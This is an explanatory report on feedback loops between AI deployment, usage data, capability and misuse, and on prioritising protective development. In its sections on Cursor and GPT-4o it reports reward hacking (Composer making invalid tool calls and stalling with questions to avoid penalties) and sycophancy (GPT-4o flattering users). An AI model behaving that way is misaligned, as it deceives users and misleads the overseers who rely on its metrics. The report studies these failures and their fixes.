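# Feedback loops between deployment, data and misuse in generative AI, and the case for differential technological development

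## The argument and the terms it uses

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, code and other material after training on very large collections of examples. Companies put these models into apps, sell access to them through programming interfaces, or publish their parameters for anyone to download. All three count as deployment. People who use a deployed model leave behind prompts, replies, edits and ratings, along with records of the work that AI agents do for them. Where a developer can train on this material, it is usage data. One argument for caution about generative AI starts from usage data and ends with a recommendation about which technologies to develop first:

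1. Deployment produces usage data.
2. Usage data makes later models more capable.
3. More capable models lower misuse barriers, meaning the skill, knowledge, time, money or material that a person needs to cause a given harm.
4. Developers deploy better models more widely, so the cycle repeats.
5. Safeguards on the models, and society's other defences, grow more slowly than the cycle.
6. Therefore protective development should take priority over capability scaling, that is, over making models more powerful across the board.

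This report reconstructs the chain of argument from economists' work on the advantages firms gain from customer data, research on AI misuse, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal about the order in which technologies arrive. Those writers were addressing different questions, and the argument is weakest where it connects their answers.

### How developers train, deploy and update a model

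The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages that overlap in practice (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Developers first collect data and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

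Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Outputs can be judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by checking whether the answer is correct. Next the developers build a system around the model, which can include a chat window, web access, filters, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. After releasing the system, they gather feedback from users and make updates, often by further fine-tuning. This avoids repeating pre-training and lets capabilities accumulate from one round to the next.

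Premises 1 and 2 connect at that last stage. Conversations with users change a model's weights only if the developer keeps the records, selects from them and trains the model again, so any improvement from deployment depends on the company's decision. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. That makes premise 2 more plausible, since user feedback enters most easily during post-training. But post-training also includes practice on problems with checkable answers, which needs no users.

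### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change ends up affecting itself. In a positive feedback loop, the change increases itself; "positive" does not mean good. Diners in a busy restaurant raise their voices to be heard, which makes the room louder, so they raise their voices again. In a negative feedback loop, the change reduces itself. When a room grows too warm, a thermostat switches off the heating and the room cools. Positive loops do not always grow without limit. The noise in the restaurant levels off because each round adds less than the one before. The share of a change that returns after one trip round the loop is called the loop gain.

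Premises 1, 2 and 4 together describe a positive feedback loop that economists had described before chatbots were popular. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call it data-enabled learning. A company with more data makes a better product, attracts more customers and so gathers more data. The navigation app Waze, for example, predicts traffic better when more drivers use it. By April 2024, a commentary in Fortune (2024) had applied the idea to chatbots and warned of a near-monopoly like the one in web search. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, describes "dynamic data feedback loops", in which the firms that control a deployed system capture the data its users generate and train on it.

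Hagiu and Wright ask whether data protects a company from its rivals, whereas the argument for caution is about how capable models become, whoever makes them. They give seven reasons why a lead in data may be worth less than it seems. Several of these also count against premise 2: customer data may matter little to the quality of the product, its value may level off after a modest amount, it may go out of date, or lessons from one user may help only that user. The other reasons don't weaken premise 2. For example, if a rival copies an improvement, the leader loses its edge, but there are now two improved products instead of one. A competition authority would welcome that result, though someone worried about misuse might not.

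The term "data flywheel" can also mislead. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use it to describe a company that gets better with experience at adapting someone else's model for its own customers. This ties the company to the model it knows, but in their analysis the quality of the underlying model stays fixed. This kind of flywheel can therefore operate for years without making premise 2 true.

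A feedback loop that runs through data does not necessarily improve models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how the outputs of today's models enter public text and then the training data of later models, so that errors and biases can compound over generations. Training on large amounts of machine-made data can, in some circumstances, make models worse.

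Even where usage data helps improve models, other feedback loops contribute too. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, accept that feedback from users improves model performance but say that it is "not the main source of quality gains". They describe a separate "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a financial loop, in which capability raises a firm's revenue and the firm uses that revenue to buy more chips and data. A developer that deleted all its users' conversations would still have both loops.

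Premise 4 is a tendency with exceptions. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, still had a significant lead in user numbers, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first. People can keep using a product out of habit even when its quality no longer gives them a reason to stay.

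### Misuse barriers and safeguards

The argument moves beyond economics with premise 3, which rests on dual use. The skill that makes a model valuable also makes it dangerous in some hands. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems able to write functional code also help create malware, and that systems able to summarise scientific literature might help malicious actors plan attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried about a world where individuals have a "superintelligent genius in their pocket", and particularly about biological weapons.

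Misuse can require knowledge, skill, time and materials, and a model does not lower these barriers equally. Good advice replaces knowledge and saves time, but it does not provide a pathogen or a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much such material obstacles still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. A cyberattack needs little material, so the barrier is mostly skill and time, and a coding model supplies the skill and shortens the work.

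A safeguard is a measure, controlled by whoever builds or runs a model, that stops the model from helping with harm. Barriers depend instead on the would-be attacker's circumstances. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says a developer can justify a release by showing either that the model can't do the dangerous thing, or that it can but controls keep the risk tolerably low. The controls include training the model to refuse, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and guarding the weights, since someone who has the weights may be able to bypass the other controls. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that last protection. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

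Developers can also keep harmful knowledge out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes early signs that this works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. However, strong coding ability is useful for attacks and is also much of what customers pay for, so a developer cannot remove it without making the product much less useful to them.

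Premise 3 needs qualifying, because more capability lowers barriers to misuse only to the extent that safeguards are missing or fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. A new model with strong safeguards might give an ordinary criminal less help than its less capable predecessor did. Much of the argument therefore depends on premise 5.

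### Misuse as a side effect

The numbered list has a gap. Premise 3, on misuse, appears between two steps of a cycle, but the cycle does not need it. Without it, deployment still yields data, data still improves models, and better models still attract more users. At first, misuse is a side effect that increases as the cycle grows but does not contribute to that growth.

Misuse is part of a feedback loop only if it changes later data, models or deployment. The loop is negative when a developer studies attempted attacks and trains the next model to resist them, or holds back a release after the previous one was abused. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that cyberattackers steal critical AI software and use it to build more powerful systems. If they used a model to carry out the theft, the loop would be positive, because misuse of one model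 would have helped produce more capable ones.

It matters for policy whether misuse is only a side effect of the cycle or also feeds back into it. If it is only a side effect, misuse rises with capability and stops rising when capability does, other things being equal, and better safeguards would reduce the harm without slowing the cycle. If it feeds back, the amount of misuse also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders learn from it, so a forecast based on capability alone will be wrong.

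Expected misuse can also affect the cycle before anyone is hurt. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company was acting on something like premise 5, and this interrupted the process described in premise 4.

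### What would count as evidence

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical, so each could turn out false. Premise 1 is the easiest to check, using companies' terms of service and their accounts of what they collect. Testing premise 2 requires comparing otherwise identical models that a developer trained with and without usage data. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models.

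Premise 3 is about people, so a model's exam scores cannot settle it. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers call the difference in their performance uplift. Usage figures from before and after a better model appears, adjusted for price and marketing, would help test premise 4. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by late 2025, but that total does not show how many chose them for their quality.

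Premise 5 compares two speeds, and much of the writing in its favour is about how slowly governments act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes society's "adaptation lag" as arguably a problem already. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Slow government does not mean that every defence is slow, since a company can change a filter far faster than a parliament can pass a law. A fair test would take one danger at a time and compare when the capability reached people likely to misuse it with when an adequate defence was in place.

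Unlike premises 1 to 5, statement 6 says what people should do, so measurements of those premises cannot establish it alone. It also requires a judgement about how to weigh rare, severe harms against benefits that would arrive later, and some evidence that changing priorities would affect the order in which technologies appear. Bostrom made the original case for such reordering in *Existential Risks*, where he named it differential technological development and used nanotechnology and biotechnology as examples. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence how fast and in what sequence technologies arrive.

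Usage data played no part in his reasoning, and statement 6 could hold without it. If capability rose only because companies bought more chips, premises 3 and 5 would still give a reason to put protection first. The data loop adds the claim that releasing a model today speeds up the arrival of a more dangerous one. Holding back a release temporarily keeps that model from people who would misuse it, and if the claim is right, it also slows the whole cycle. If the claim is wrong, holding back does little, at least through data, to delay the next model.

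## How people's use of a model becomes training data

A developer needs records of its customers' conversations, and permission to use them, before it can train on them. The large American developers now have both for their consumer products unless the customer objects. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies, help pages and notices for the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon the evidence is thinner, because its written policies contain nothing about AI training and King and colleagues had to rely on a notice in the chat window.

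Anthropic held out longest, and until September 2025 it trained only on the chats of people who had agreed to it. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic presented the change as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using its chatbot, Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic now keeps new chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

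The policies of 2026 follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lets the company train on people's activity in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. Microsoft also lets users of its consumer chatbot, Copilot, opt out, and Google puts the control in the activity settings of its Gemini apps. On 24 April 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's code, began training on data from individual users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, unless they opt out.

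Refusing has limits. If someone who has opted out of training rates one of ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. And when Claude users switch training off, their earlier chats stay in models that Anthropic has already trained and in training runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API. Anthropic excludes data from its work, government and education products and its API from training, and GitHub excludes data from its Business and Enterprise plans. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which companies get privacy by default while consumers must ask for it or cannot get it.

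Premise 1, that deployment produces usage data, therefore holds best for consumer apps and much less well for paid interfaces. It hardly holds at all for published weights, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends its developer no data. But the consumer apps are very large. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 700 million that August, according to King and colleagues. The policies allow companies to train on users' chats, but they don't show how many of those chats any company has actually trained on.

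### From a conversation to a new version

The process starts with logging, which covers much more than typed questions. GitHub may collect the suggestions that programmers accept or change, the code around the cursor, their comments and file names, and how they move through a project. The model's developer then removes material it has no right to use or doesn't want. Anthropic detaches chats from account identifiers and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Of the six companies in the Stanford comparison, only Microsoft named specific kinds of personal information that it removes from chats before training.

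Most of what remains is ordinary conversation, which a training algorithm can do little with until someone decides what counts as success. Explicit ratings are the simplest evidence. A thumbs-down is easy to convert into a number, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. Implicit signals come from what people do next, such as when a programmer keeps or deletes an edit, or a user sends an annoyed correction.

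Agents also leave records of their work, such as the files they opened, the commands they ran and the results that came back. The permission users give Anthropic to train on their data covers coding sessions as well as chats, and OpenAI has a separate Codex setting for training on what it calls "full environments". These records are long and full of false starts, so the developer has to work out which steps led to a good result.

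The developer next turns the signal into something the model can learn from. This can be a reward, which is a number for how good the reply was, or a corrected answer, which the model learns to produce instead of its first attempt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

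In the last step, OpenAI tests the new version on standard sets of questions, has experienced staff try it and checks it for safety problems. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old version. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the update to everyone and starts a new round of logging.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

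The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has published the most detailed account of this process happening in real time. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. These imitate a computer well, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to imitate, so Cursor wanted real users in training.

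In each cycle, the editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and turns them into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it.

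The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because feedback is most useful when it is about the version being trained, and after a few updates, older feedback is about a model that has since changed.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, number of users or length of test, so it is hard to judge how much a week or a month of this training would add. The measures also concern users' satisfaction with work they were already giving the model. The gains make it a better tool for that work, but they are only indirect evidence that it can do anything harder than before.

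Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. In one case, the problem involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model was penalised for failing a task but not for making an invalid call. This pushed the model towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

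In the other case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer changed, and Composer lost nothing for code it did not write. It could therefore avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question to put off a risky edit. Sometimes a question is the right response, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

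Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work among real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object. They add that this holds only if the reward accurately captures what users want. In both of these cases it did not, and engineers had to find and repair the fault.

### Experiments with logged conversations

Outside the companies, much of the research relies on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations. Users shared their logs in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified the users' messages and found that 26.51% were new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the figure was 83.15%. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise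 or satisfaction, so the feedback available for training comes mostly from these repeated attempts.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used those complaints to train a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. On conversations held back from training, a judge model preferred the Llama model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52% afterwards. In a smaller test, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons.

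The complaints account for only part of that gain. Jin and colleagues also trained a version that rewrote its replies without seeing what the user had said about them, and it reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the two versions scored almost the same, at 35.2% with the feedback and 34.7% without it. Both had trained on real users' requests, which may have helped even without the feedback.

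The data also needed heavy filtering. When Jin and colleagues skipped having other models screen the rewrites for quality, most of the improvement disappeared, leaving a gain of 2.5 points on the user-based test. The best support for premise 2 in their results seems to be a rise in average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, from 26.5% to 31.8%. But they simulated the users, because there was no public dataset of people working through hard reasoning problems with a model. The simulated users pointed to steps in mathematical solutions that human annotators had already marked as wrong, and real users would often miss these errors.

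Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a follow-up message without a rewrite or a separate judge. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier reply. The learning signal for a token is

log P(token | conversation, follow-up) − log P(token | conversation).

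Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. When the model recalculates the probability of each word in its answer with the complaint included, the superfluous words become less likely, and the update makes them rarer in future. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own behaviour in hindsight.

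Researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another group had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard prompts that included mathematics and coding. When it was trained on 14,000 random conversations instead, it still followed instructions a little better than before, but its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4. These changes were small. Training on the logged answers as examples to imitate did more harm, lowering the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Many of those answers came from older models and had left users dissatisfied.

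Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more doubtful about the value of complaints as training data. They had a stronger model rewrite the replies that users had disliked, taking the complaints into account, and trained a model on the rewrites. This improved scores on MTBench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

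A side experiment suggests that this happens because a correction can satisfy the person who asked for it without improving the answer for anyone else. On one dataset, an automatic judge compared these rewrites with answers that the same stronger model wrote from scratch. The rewrites won 48% of the time when the judge was given the user's complaint, but 19% when it was given only the original question.

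One message may also contain several requests that call for different treatment. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. The model should always get the fact right and keep to the limit, but use kitchen analogies only where they fit. The request for a poem is not feedback on the earlier answer. Li and colleagues train separate parts of the system on the general corrections and the conditional preferences, and discard the rest.

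*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a live code-completion product, in which a model suggests the next piece of a program as a developer types and the developer fixes the result. The system records the code before and after the cursor and waits until the developer has finished with the gap between them. It then treats whatever code is in the gap as the correct answer to the original request, so developers don't have to rate suggestions. Another model shortens this answer to the length of a useful suggestion and helps screen out bad examples.

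After the model was trained on data from developers at Tencent Cloud, users accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%. Dong and colleagues report that the model also did better for users outside the company, and that results kept improving as they added data, with no sign of levelling off. This counts against one of Hagiu and Wright's doubts about customer data in general, at least for this task. GitHub also saw higher acceptance rates in several programming languages after training on data from Microsoft employees, though it published no figures.

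Code completion is a nearly ideal way to collect training data from use. Programmers need working code, so what they leave in the file is usually better than what the model first suggested, and it gives the corrected answer rather than just feedback on the suggestion. Few chatbot conversations end with such a clear record of what the reply should have been. Premise 2 therefore has its best experimental support in settings where the system can record the user's finished work. This support doesn't establish how much such data adds to overall progress in AI.

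### When users teach the wrong lesson

Learning from users can also make a model worse. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this over much longer periods than most researchers do. He gave two very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, 30 tasks a day, such as shopping on a simulated website. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some for a simulated year.

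When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then declined. Judges that relied on the user's reactions had trouble interpreting politeness. One version counted it as success when users politely gave up, for example by thanking the assistant for trying. In three of the five runs with that version, the model collapsed after a single night of training on the resulting data.

A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five lives close to the results of a judge that knew the true outcomes. Performance then faded because there were too few lessons, although they were still accurate. By day 60, it had dropped to the level of the self-judging models.

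In a customer-service test, users could not see whether the assistant had completed their request. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it selected were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse results (correlation −0.81).

Commercial models are far larger than these, and real customers may be ruder, but outcomes that users can't see are a problem for models of any size. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, while someone who asks about a tax rule may be pleased with a wrong answer because they can't tell that it's wrong.

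Users can also approve of what a developer is trying to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some of the praise came from people who had just succeeded with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. Rewarding whatever pleased the user would therefore weaken the safeguards. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation has the same weakness, because it cannot by itself distinguish a well-meaning correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

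The best-known failure involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people. An update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

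OpenAI says user ratings were one of several causes of the model's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and, among other things, changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

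OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI was using approval both to train the model and to check the result, so a model that had become better at winning approval could pass.

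The episode bears on premise 2 because usage data improved the model by the measure of user approval but made it no more capable in any sense that matters for misuse. Deployment also exposed the mistake. OpenAI spotted it within two days by monitoring early use and user feedback, and then reversed the update, which is an example of a negative feedback loop. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

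## How much usage data contributes to AI progress

The experiments with logged conversations and code completion found that usage data can improve a model. Premises 1, 2 and 4 form a loop that matters only if the improvement also attracts more use and the data from that use improves the model again by more than a trivial amount. Economists measure links like these by elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

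### Loop gain

The strength of the loop depends on three elasticities:

- usage with respect to capability (premise 4)
- data with respect to usage (premise 1)
- capability with respect to data (premise 2)

Their product is the loop gain, G. Suppose a better training method raises capability by 10%. One trip round the loop adds 10% × G, the next adds 10% × G², and so on. If G is between 0 and 1, each addition is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches

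10% × (1 + G + G² + …) = 10% / (1 − G).

If G is 1 or more, the additions don't shrink, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of new users.

AI companies do not publish these elasticities, so the values in this example are invented. Let a 1% gain in capability bring 1.5% more usage, let data grow in proportion to usage, and let 1% more data raise capability by 0.1%. Then G = 1.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the 10% gain ends near 11.8%. The loop exists, but it hardly matters. With G = 0.8, the same gain ends at 50%. (Simple addition of percentages is accurate only for small changes. With compounding, the second figure would be about 61%.)

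G does not measure how fast this happens. In the second case, the total has reached only about 37% after five cycles. Cursor completes five cycles in about a day, but a developer that saves its users' chats for the next major model might need years.

The link from usage to data is probably the easiest to estimate. Its elasticity is close to 1 as long as a steady share of use produces training data. People who opt out reduce the amount of data, but they don't change the elasticity unless their share grows. The elasticity would fall if most new use came from business customers, whose data the large developers exclude from training by default. The link from capability to usage is harder to estimate because price, marketing and habit also affect usage. OpenAI kept its lead in users after rivals had overtaken GPT-4, so differences in quality may have little effect on which company people use,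 even if better models increase the use of AI overall.

### Diminishing returns

The link from data to capability is where the loop seems weakest. Kolt and colleagues summarise research on "scaling laws", according to which a model's error in training falls as a power law when developers increase its size, its data or the computing power they use. For data, the relationship is

error ∝ D^−β,

where D is the amount of data and β sets how quickly the error falls. If β is 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.1, or 0.93, which is a cut of about 7%. The next cut of 7% takes another doubling, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

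If capability is the inverse of error, β is also the elasticity of capability with respect to data, which is 0.1 in the worked example. For G to reach 1 with the other two values unchanged, β would have to be about 0.67, which means each doubling of the data would remove 37% of the error.

Even 0.1 may be too high, because D covers everything the model learns from. If usage data makes up a tenth of the total and is as useful per word as the rest, 1% more of it adds only 0.1% to D, which lowers the elasticity to 0.01 and G to 0.015. But developers mostly use this data in post-training, where a small amount of well-chosen material can change a model a lot, so its share of the total probably understates its value. In the Tencent code-completion study, results were still improving as Dong and colleagues added data.

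The value also depends on which ability is measured. When Li and colleagues trained a model on WildFB, a collection of user feedback, it got better at following instructions and at general chat, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge-intensive reasoning, hardly changed. They attribute this partly to the training tasks, which resembled everyday requests to an assistant. A single elasticity for "capability" therefore hides differences between abilities. For premise 3, this is mildly reassuring about misuse that requires scientific reasoning, but less so about cyberattacks, because usage data has worked best for coding.

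A model's abilities can also change suddenly even when average error follows a smooth curve. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which was larger than its predecessor but built in much the same way, and could learn a new task from a few demonstrations. We therefore can't use the value of β to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have. They record which link a person clicks, how long the pointer hovers over it and how quickly the person returns to try another. Economists and a US court have examined what this data is worth.

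Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran the kind of test needed to assess premise 2. They kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it used. Its results improved with more data about rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic they studied and accounted for the overall differences in search result quality. A likely reason is that even a small search engine already has enough data about common queries, so diminishing returns set in early for common queries and late for rare ones.

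Navboost, one of the systems Google uses to improve its search results, trains on 13 months of user data. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would take more than 17 years to receive as much, according to a passage of the court's opinion in the US government's competition case against Google, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google therefore collects data about 16 times as fast. If the power law with β = 0.1 applied to search, which nobody has shown, 16 times the data would mean about 24% less error. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes the court's earlier finding that Google's exclusive agreements kept rivals from getting the user queries they needed to compete.

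Witnesses disagreed about how quickly the value of data levels off. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that a search engine that sees more queries will be better "by definition". Kevin Murphy, an expert witness for Google, said there are nearly always diminishing returns, but accepted that data can stay valuable after they set in. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines* reproduces the plaintiffs' account of the evidence, which includes both statements. Each side had something to gain, since Microsoft wanted access to Google's data and Google wanted its advantage to look small. The two positions are compatible, and the experiment by Klein and colleagues supports both.

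Search engines are only partly comparable to generative AI. Clicks on one query reveal little about the best result for another, so a search engine needs data on each query. A language model can answer a question that nobody has asked before because it generalises from books, code and other text, so user data should be less valuable to a chatbot than to a search engine. As with rare search queries, usage data may still matter for unusual work, such as maintaining an old accounting system that few people have written about in public. Records of agents doing that work could be the best training material available.

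Klein and colleagues also conclude that requiring the large search engines to share their data would be necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. A search engine with plenty of data still needs a good algorithm, money and customers.

### Computing power, methods and other training data

Usage data is one of several possible explanations for AI progress. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train models grew by a factor of four to five a year, on average, between 2010 and 2024. The datasets for training language models grew about threefold a year. Most of that growth came before any chatbot was widely used.

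New training methods have also contributed to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their arrival brought a one-off jump in performance, and they have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, which don't require data from users.

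In subjects without enough checkable problems, developers can pay people to produce training data. A company that wants a model to be better at tax law can hire tax lawyers to write sample answers and mark the model's attempts. Each example costs far more than a logged chat, but the company chooses the subject, and a lawyer is less likely than an ordinary user to approve a wrong answer.

Models can also produce training data for other models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that such synthetic data was central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. More recently, *CUA-Master* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer as a person would. An existing model annotates examples, the agent trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Over these rounds, the agent's scores rose by more than 25 points on two benchmarks, OSWorld Verified and WeaveBench. When progress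 on simpler tasks had nearly stopped, a final stage of reinforcement learning added about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks.

The project's researchers call this positive feedback loop a flywheel, and it can run without customers. Stronger annotator models brought larger gains, while an agent that annotated data for its own next version improved only a little. Much of the progress therefore came from capability another model already had.

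Deployment also feeds the financial loop, in which revenue pays for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Business customers contribute fully to this loop, but not fully to the data loop.

The loop through money makes the data loop matter more than it would alone. When an improvement in capability drives both loops and both feed back into capability, their gains add up. Suppose, again with invented values, that the money loop has a gain of 0.45 and the data loop 0.15. With both running, a 10% improvement grows to 25%. Without the data loop, it grows to about 18%. The data loop adds nearly 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 if it ran alone. A small elasticity therefore doesn't prove that usage data is unimportant.

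### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence of a strong feedback loop in AI development is for what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop, in which AI helps with AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that building a model takes a great deal of engineering, such as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. AI now does some of this work.

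METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how far this had gone at Anthropic. It reviewed data on the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

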